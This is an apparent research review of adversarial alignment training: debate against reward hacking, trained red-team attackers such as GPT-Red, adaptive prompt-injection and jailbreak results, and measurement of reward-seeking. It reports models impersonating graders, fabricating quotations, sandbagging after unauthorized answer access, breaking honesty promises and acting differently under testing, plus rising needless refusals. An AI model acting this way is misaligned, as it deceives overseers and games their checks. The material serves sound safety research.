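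When developers know about a trick, they can retrain the grader. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to a grader's training data. The retrained graders accepted almost none of the empty answers in the test, although the researchers had kept those exact phrases out of the training data. They still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. One retrained grader protects against these tricks better than a majority vote of several vulnerable ones, but it may have other, undiscovered weaknesses.

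### Debate

Debate training keeps a single grader and adds a second player, a critic, to point out mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind on problems like those in a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, gave a short argument that the solution was wrong. The grader, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. For example, if six votes accepted the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model learned from both roles, while the grader stayed fixed. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and to train a separate model for comparison.

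| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Grader with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the grader alone and training with true answers. More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of falling as it did with the grader alone. Developers using debate would therefore depend less on stopping training at the right moment.

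When trained against the grader alone, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the grader or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The grader's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic was included, the solver didn't learn to add such comments, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The grader's verdicts continued to match the true answers for much longer. Some of this stability may reflect slower training, because the setup with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

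The critic had to learn alongside the solver, because in preliminary tests a frozen critic gave results no better than the grader alone. A fixed opponent also soon stopped being useful in some games, but here both players are also learning to influence a fixed grader, and the critic can exploit it too. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every debate, because the grader favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle error.

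The limit didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them earned more reward, and by late in training it rarely confirmed one. When the researchers weakened the grader by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its verdicts under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal grader and a single critique.

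In a separate experiment, the researchers used true answers to train the critic on a fixed set of solutions. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for getting the grader to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. To earn that reward, the critic has to persuade the grader as well as spot mistakes.

The evidence from other work is mixed. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different model on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the grader with false criticisms. Debate is also not guaranteed to catch errors that the solver, critic and grader all miss, and they may miss the same ones because the solver and critic are the same network and the grader belongs to the same model family. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate training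 on subjective questions, which lack the definite answers of mathematics, and they expect graders to find it much harder there to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

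## Training against a red team

Developers can train a language model against a red team in three ways. They can collect a fixed set of attacks and reward the model for resisting them. They can use a *frozen attacker*, a model that revises its prompts after seeing the defender's replies but whose weights never change. Or they can train the attacker alongside the defender, so that each adapts to the other. Testers have the same three options for a finished model. The attacks are either prompt injections or *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get help that the model should refuse to give.

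### Fixed and adaptive tests

Defences that look nearly perfect against fixed attacks can fail once the attacker adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve popular defences and raised the attack success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

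Two studies ran both kinds of test on newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) attacked agents that read web pages, first with existing prompt injections and then with an attacker that could revise them over up to 64 attempts per task. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco first released the study in June 2026 and later added a newer model. The fixed attacks were six standard templates, and the strongest adaptive attacker searched through several rewrites of each request. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, rated the answer harmful.

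| Study | Target | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.52% |
| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.02% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest failure rate of the seven agents in *BrowseSafe++* under fixed attacks, but Sonnet 5 did much better than GPT-5.5 once the attacker adapted. A developer choosing between them on the fixed test would have picked the agent that was weaker against adaptive attacks. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found a similar change in ranking at Cisco when they compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation.

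The two columns aren't quite comparable, because Franco counted each template as a separate attempt but a whole search as one. Even if every successful template attack had involved a different request, the templates would have broken Opus 4.8 on only 1.0% of requests and Fable 5 on 0.2%, so most of the gap remains. In *BrowseSafe++* the adaptive attacker also had more attempts. An attack with an independent 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts 47% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could account for part of the increase. For this reason, *AutoPI* (2026) recommends stating the number of attempts behind every success rate.

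An attacker does not always need to see the model's replies. Franco also had an attacker model rewrite each request once, in more persuasive terms, with no feedback. This worked on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.42% to Fable 5, but on 7.63% to the newer Fable 5.1. The full search did little better against Fable 5.1, at 8.75%. Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, so it is unclear how much of the change from Fable 5 is due to the model being attacked. Still, writing a new prompt for each request clearly worked much better than using a standard template.

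The harm from a successful attack varies too. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 81.43% of tasks. Attacks that had to make the agent change something in an application, which can do more damage, succeeded on 28.52%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 40.57% and 7.90%.

Training an adaptive attacker doesn't always work. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and describes an attempt to train an attacker against it. For most versions of the defence, the attacker's reward stayed at zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from, much like Timbers and colleagues' chess adversary. The paper therefore does not claim that the defence resists adaptive attacks.

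### Stronger attackers

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They had 16 copies of a frozen model attack the defender in each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts. The attackers had to get the defender to take a particular harmless action unrelated to its task. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which they succeeded. All columns except the last show results with 150 queries to the defender allowed.

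| Defender | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4 Argon | 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |

The three weaker attackers found no working attack on Gemini 4 Argon, but the strongest attacker broke it in 13 scenarios with 150 queries and in 34 with 320. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the human-written attacks from a well-known public competition still work on recent Gemini models.

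An attacker can also improve without any change to its weights. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stored strategies, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios. When it could save the strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%.

These rates probably overstate the danger to users. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so that the defender's knowledge of security would not help it, and a model that takes a harmless action might refuse a damaging one. They also switched off the Gemini models' external defences. In a separate test, they left those defences on, used an older benchmark with malicious goals, and gave a different attacker 25 queries. That attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios.

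### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Fixed attacks have the same weakness in training as in testing, because a model can learn to resist those attacks and little else. To address this, OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, together with its defenders. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model, and calls this the largest documented safety training run.

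Each round begins with a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red may change only a few unprotected files or one piece of outside material, such as a web page or an email. It can try attacks on the defender and see the results before submitting a final version. If automatic checks find that the attack broke the rules, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task. The learning algorithm then updates both models.

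OpenAI compared this with two methods that take less compute, using a smaller model as the defender. In one, a frozen attacker wrote prompts without querying the defender, and in the other, the frozen attacker could query the defender and revise its prompts. The defender that trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests. The attackers also improved steadily. When OpenAI matched attackers and defenders from different stages of the run, later attackers nearly always did better than earlier ones against both old and new defenders.

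When OpenAI trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker got better mainly at beating that defender. It did worse against held-out defenders and was more likely to repeat the same strategies. When a single defender was trained alongside it, the attacker still often settled on one narrow class of attack. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied population of defenders, including its most robust earlier models. In a related experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each one against the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. OpenAI describes these experiments only briefly, so it is hard to say how much variety the population added.

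GPT-Red did well in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI recreated scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Staff from several AI companies, including OpenAI, helped to study that competition. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the recreated scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

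### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to generate attacks and included them in GPT-5.6's training. During its own training, GPT-Red had learned alongside other defenders, so it could learn from their defences but not from GPT-5.6's.

The table shows the main results for GPT-5.6. The last row comes from Anthropic, and the others from OpenAI.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
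|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Includes GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Exercise in held-out scenarios | GPT-Red, adapting its prompts | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeed |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | People attacking earlier models | None succeed |
| Anthropic's prompt-injection benchmark | A fixed collection | 3.1% succeed on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |

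The first row shows the hardest of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of use and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these during training, but nearly half the attacks still succeeded in the worst case. OpenAI notes that mislabelled and ambiguous examples keep some scores below 100%, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower.

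The exercise in the second row used new scenarios, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 could have learned to recognize patterns specific to GPT-Red, and this test would not reveal that. KataGo's patched networks also beat the adversary they had trained against and then lost to versions of it that researchers tuned further. The equivalent test here would be to continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and then attack again, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

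The 4% figure is also an average over attempts, and a real attacker can try more than once. An average can hide particular weaknesses. An earlier attacker that specialized in one type of direct attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time. Its attacks still succeed against GPT-5.6 about 4% of the time, roughly 80 times the rate for GPT-Red's direct attacks in general.

The replayed human attacks are useful because GPT-Red did not write them. GPT-5.6 resisted them all (a human check found that its one apparent failure was a grading mistake), so it must have learned more than how to spot GPT-Red's style. But these are fixed attacks that people wrote against older models. Recent Gemini models also resist nearly all of the competition's attacks, yet Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker still succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios.

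Anthropic's benchmark is the best outside evidence, and it shows almost no progress from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. According to results reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have trained its models on similar attacks, so the comparison between the companies deserves some caution, but this matters less when comparing two OpenAI models. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

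Sol's results in the two companies' tests are compatible, because Anthropic's 3.1% for a single attempt is close to OpenAI's figure. The results for the smaller versions of GPT-5.6 are harder to explain. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the smaller Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Anthropic's benchmark the order is reversed, with rates of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The smaller models may have learned to resist the kinds of attack in OpenAI's tests but generalized less well to others.

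Outside researchers do not appear to have published a test in which they adapted an attacker to GPT-5.6 or any later OpenAI model. The closest is the *BrowseSafe++* result for GPT-5.5, where adaptation raised the attack success rate from 0.49% to 65.23%, even though OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. GPT-5.6 was trained against a stronger attacker and may do better, but OpenAI's own exercise is not enough to establish that.

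### Smaller experiments with learning attackers

Academic and industry researchers have trained attackers and defenders together using much smaller models, and they publish more detailed comparisons. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both roles. The model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers it, and other models grade the result.

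Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe according to the grader. The defender can always refuse, which they assume scores zero, so the defender's equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt produced an answer that scored below zero, the attacker could gain by always using that prompt, and the two strategies would not be in equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. Even if it did, the proof would not cover harmful answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

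Models trained with Self-RedTeam were substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks than models trained on a fixed set of attacks. The method also cut attack success rates by up to 95% in models that had already had ordinary safety training.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, against a 7B Qwen2.5 model before and after each kind of training. WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed collections of jailbreak prompts. PAIR, TAP and GCG are adaptive attacks that neither method used in training.

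| Defender | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam on every test except GCG, where its advantage disappears. GCG is the attack that least resembles AdvGame's training. It requires access to the model's weights and produces text that need not be readable, whereas PAIR and TAP write prompts in ordinary language, as AdvGame's own attacker does. The results also depend on the model. With an 8B Llama model, DAN prompts succeeded 42.0% of the time after AdvGame, compared with 49.3% before training and 32.3% after Self-RedTeam.

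Paulus and colleagues also tested whether the attacker has to learn. They replaced it with one that had learned only to write in the right format. WildJailbreak prompts then succeeded 16.6% of the time instead of 8.5%, and DAN prompts 15.0% instead of 10.3%. The original model's rates were 69.6% and 36.3%, so a learning attacker clearly helped, but most of the improvement came without one.

Other parts of the method mattered more. When the grader scored each answer separately instead of comparing two answers, success on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%. When the training examples came from the latest versions of the models instead of a running average of recent versions, it rose to 49.5%. Comparing two complete methods, such as AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from how the attacker learns.

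### Attackers that lose their variety

Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that training an attacker and defender together, as Self-RedTeam does, produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning, than training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker facing a fixed defender started with varied attacks but gradually fell back on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the original request was about.

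Joint training doesn't always keep an attacker's strategies varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe AdvGRPO, a method that trains the attacker alone first and then trains the attacker and defender in turns. Their attacker gradually settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests. They tried two remedies that keep a model's choice of words more random. One increased the variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. Both remedies act on word choice, and an attacker can vary its wording a great deal while making essentially the same argument.

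The defender's results fit this pattern. After a 7B Qwen model trained against a 14B attacker, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on the HarmBench benchmark and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. DAN prompts, which are less similar to the attacker's prompts, still succeeded 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may be the reason, but they did not test this by training a defender against more varied ones. They propose rewarding the attacker for new strategies, an approach that has had mixed results in games.

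An attacker trained against one model can still succeed against many others. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one against GPT-4.1 alone, and it succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench requests. Against three smaller models it hadn't trained against, it succeeded on between 82.0% and 88.5%. OpenAI's attackers did worse on held-out defenders after training against only one, but those defenders were probably much harder to break. If many models share a weakness, an attacker needs only one strategy to beat them all. There is some evidence of this in newer models too. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker worked on each of seven agents separately, and 28% of tasks had a successful attack against all seven.

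The attacker's strength also affects what the defender learns. Training against a 7B attacker instead of the 14B one resulted in an attack success rate of 31.7% on WildJailbreak, compared with 21.2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that an attacker without a head start was too easy to resist, so the defender had little to learn from. Removing the head start raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the size of this effect is uncertain because results varied widely between the three runs.

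### Needless refusals and lost ability

All three methods include harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them, to discourage blanket refusals, but the defenders still became more cautious. The table shows how often they refused harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble harmful ones, and how they scored on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the percentages before and after training.

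| Method and defender | Needless refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 7B | 0 → 1.6 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | 0 → 5.6 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| AdvGRPO with 7B attacker, Qwen 7B | 0.8 → 4.4 | 73.5 → 73.4 |
| AdvGRPO with 14B attacker, Qwen 7B | 0.8 → 11.2 | 73.5 → 73.3 |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama 8B | 1.2 → 27.2 | 69.3 → 64.8 |
| AdvGame, Llama 8B | 1.2 → 30.1 | 69.3 → 69.1 |

How often a defender refuses harmless prompts depends more on which model is trained than on the method. Both methods that trained a Llama model left it refusing more than a quarter of these harmless prompts, while the Qwen models usually refused far fewer. In AdvGRPO, the stronger attacker produced a safer defender but also more than doubled its needless refusals.

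The models mostly kept their general ability. The exception was Llama trained with Self-RedTeam, which lost 4.5 points on MMLU and fell from 33.6 to 13.6 on a benchmark of difficult user requests. Training the same model with AdvGame instead raised its score on that benchmark to 41.0. The Self-RedTeam results may not show the method at its best, because Paulus and colleagues trained this version themselves and the method's creators describe an optional extra step that protects conversational quality.

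Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6% of the prompts in XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's. Nearly all of this 14-point gap comes from a difference in measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the original Qwen model at 95.6%, but they took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, who had measured the original model at 82.4%, so neither method changed the model's behavior by much.

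Refusals also complicate the results for frontier models. Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of Franco's attack prompts, while Fable 5 answered only 56.1%. Among the prompts each model answered, the adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5, so Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes mainly from declining to answer. Declining is the right response to a harmful request, so it should count in Fable 5's favour here. It would be a drawback only if Fable 5 also declined harmless requests more often, which Franco did not test.

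OpenAI says it checked GPT-5.6 for both problems and found that the model's normal abilities were unaffected and that its robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI's paper and announcement give no refusal rates, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-5.6's side effects with those of the smaller models.

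## Where alignment training differs from a game

The results from poker and Go depend on several conditions that hold because of the games' rules. Alignment training meets only some of these conditions, and the number it meets depends on the evaluator.

| Condition | Poker and Go | Red team whose success a program can check | Grader of open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is the true payoff | Yes | Mostly | No |
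| One side's gain is the other's loss | Yes | Partly | No |
| Search can find strong opponents | Yes | Often | Only with an outside check |
| Losses average out over many rounds | Yes | Not if one failure is serious | Depends on the task |
| The system behaves the same in tests as in use | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

### What the games guarantee

A poker program's winnings are what its developers want to increase. Even if they train it in a simplified game, they can play the finished strategy in the real game and measure its winnings. In alignment training, a grader's score is only an estimate of what developers want, so a best response to the grader also exploits the grader's mistakes. For essays or medical advice, developers may have only other graders to check the result.

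Poker also has a safe strategy, equilibrium play, because two players who take both seats equally often are in the same position, whereas attackers and defenders have different roles. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and a failed one is worth 0 to both. With a finite number of possible attacks and defences, this game also has a value, but it might be bad for the defender, since even the best possible defender could fail 30% of the time against the best attacker.

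The two sides' interests are also not exactly opposed when the defender has to be useful. In GPT-Red's training, for example, neither side earned a reward if the defender ignored the attack but failed to finish its task.

A frozen grader is not a player, because it gains nothing when the model does badly. Developers can create a kind of game by letting an imaginary opponent choose which of several graders scores each answer, which amounts to using the lowest score any of them gives. A strategy that does well in this game is safe only against those graders, and the game does not remove errors they all share.

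Adversarial search works well in Go because the rules determine a winner after every game, so the result always shows whether the adversary succeeded. An adversary trying to fool a grader must find bad answers that score highly. An answer key identifies these in school mathematics, but for essays the adversary has only the score, which can't distinguish a bad essay that fooled the grader from a good one. Population training has the same difficulty because its guarantee holds only if the search for a best response succeeds.

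Exploitability is an average over many hands, and a poker player who loses a large pot can win the money back, but an agent that sends a customer's private data to an attacker cannot undo the harm by handling the next thousand messages correctly. Mixed strategies are also less useful when a single failure can do this much harm. Suppose a developer answers each request with one of ten models chosen at random, and a particular attack works on only one of them. The attack fails 90% of the time, but an attacker who tries it 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Averages are more informative for tasks like marking homework, where individual mistakes do little harm.

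A poker program plays the same strategy whether or not researchers are measuring it, but a language model can notice signs that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a grader and the users preferred different coding styles. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and chose the users' style. The paper also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. These cases don't show how common such behavior is. But if a model acts differently when it recognizes a test, even testing it against a strong adversary may show only how it behaves in tests.

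### Outcomes that a program can check

Red-teaming is most like a game when a program can decide whether an attack worked. If the attacker's goal is to make an agent send a file to a particular address, a program can check the agent's log for the transfer. The attacker can try thousands of variations and know which ones succeeded, and the agent can't earn a better score by explaining itself persuasively. Jailbreaks are less like a game because a person or model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, as Franco's panel of judge models did.

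Knowing the right answer doesn't always make the score reliable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a Claude Haiku 4.5 model as an auditor that investigates other models and reports worrying behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then planted a known behavior in each target model's instructions and graded the auditor pass or fail. That should have been easier to check, but the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established.

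A reward based on comparisons was harder to exploit. A judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, so the behavior to find was the same in both. Rosu and Wang also made half the training targets harmless, to keep the auditor from raising false alarms. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with an audit quality score of 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also did well on harder targets whose behaviors came from fine-tuning instead of written instructions. Planted behaviors give developers something close to an answer key, which auditing otherwise lacks, but the auditor may still miss kinds of behavior that nobody thought to plant.

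### What varied graders may teach

Adding harmless targets helped Rosu and Wang because an auditor that always reports a problem does badly when half the targets have none. This is the main argument for variety, since a trick that works on one grader stops being useful when it fails on others.

The main worry is that varied graders may instead teach a model to work out what its current grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. A model that only repeats behavior that earned reward in the past is not reward-seeking, even if it has learned to exploit a grader.

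An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose three graders each have one weakness. A trick aimed at one grader's weakness earns 1.0 from that grader and 0.4 from each of the other two, while honest work earns 0.8 from all three. In the last column, a randomly chosen grader scores each answer.

| Strategy | Trained with one grader | Trained with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Always use one grader's trick | 1.0 | 0.6 |
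| Do honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Identify the grader, then use its trick | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Guess the grader, then use its trick | – | 0.6 |

The trick scores higher than honest work when there is one grader, but lower when there are three, unless the model can identify which grader it faces. If it identifies the grader correctly with probability q, its expected score is q + 0.4(1 − q), which exceeds the 0.8 from honest work only when q is above two-thirds. A model could also use a trick only when it had strong evidence of which grader it faced, and do honest work otherwise, so even occasional clues would raise its expected score.

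Developers can reduce the reward for identifying graders by hiding which one is in use. They can also average the scores of all three graders on every answer, which leaves no single grader to identify. Averaging does not remove errors the graders share, and a model can still learn to think about what the whole panel will reward.

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* predicts that when training switches between objectives, the result will depend on how easily the model can tell its training environments apart and how much pressure there is to use the same internal mechanisms in all of them. The model might develop one general approach, separate behaviors for different environments, or strategies that keep changing.

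### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out when reward-seeking would win out over local skills. In each environment, a system either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, and either approach can eventually do the task perfectly. Reward-seeking becomes more common while it gets more reward than the local skill, and each approach improves faster the more the system uses it. If reward-seeking starts out more effective but rare, it has to spread before the local skill catches up.

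Training in one environment also changes behavior in similar ones, so reward-seeking that works in many environments is reinforced by training in all of them. If 300 training examples are divided equally among three graders, a trick that works with only one grader has at most 100 chances to earn a reward, while a strategy that works with all three has 300. In the toy model, training in enough different environments can make this general reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more environments are needed, and each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies that number by roughly the same factor.

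This result assumes that reward-seeking begins with an advantage and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that improving one doesn't improve the other, which the post calls unrealistic. Commenters pointed out that thinking about reward has no downside in the model, and that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training environments should favour any widely useful skill, including doing the task well, so the worry depends on reward-seeking earning more reward than honest work.

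In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, and tested it on several reinforcement-learning setups. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes the framework as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The team argues that such measurements would give researchers a shared basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

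*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to track traits during training. Let z measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, w averages 1, and the change in the average trait is

Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz).

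The first term is selection, which makes answers with the trait more or less likely. The second covers changes in the trait itself. Suppose half the answers mention the grader, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and the probability of the rest by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%. The trait can spread without causing the higher reward if it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons.

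The researchers tested the equation on features inside a language model learning school mathematics. They held the measure of each feature fixed, so that only selection could change its average, and trained for 20 steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but features with the same initial correlation could follow different paths. A developer could use this to look for early signs that thinking about graders is becoming more common, but the experiment used only one kind of task and did not test the effect of variety.

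### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues distinguish them by changing what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents that make opposite claims. One copy learns, for example, that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learns the reverse. If the copies then behave differently in the same test, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

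The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test. They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

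| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behavior. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies is more informative than looking at either rate alone.

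Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader and another authority preferred different styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities. If the trend had arisen only because a more capable model learned more from the documents, the model's sensitivity to the other authorities should have grown too. The size of the trend varied between evaluations.

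They also tested gpt-oss-120b before and after it was trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the documents concerned other behavior. Training on obvious reward hacking may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

These experiments show that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not that variety caused it, because the later o3 checkpoints had received more training of every kind. A direct test would keep the amount of training fixed and change only the number of graders or environments. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the results can't be applied directly to the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training alone would remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts every grader's preferences earns high rewards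 from all of them.

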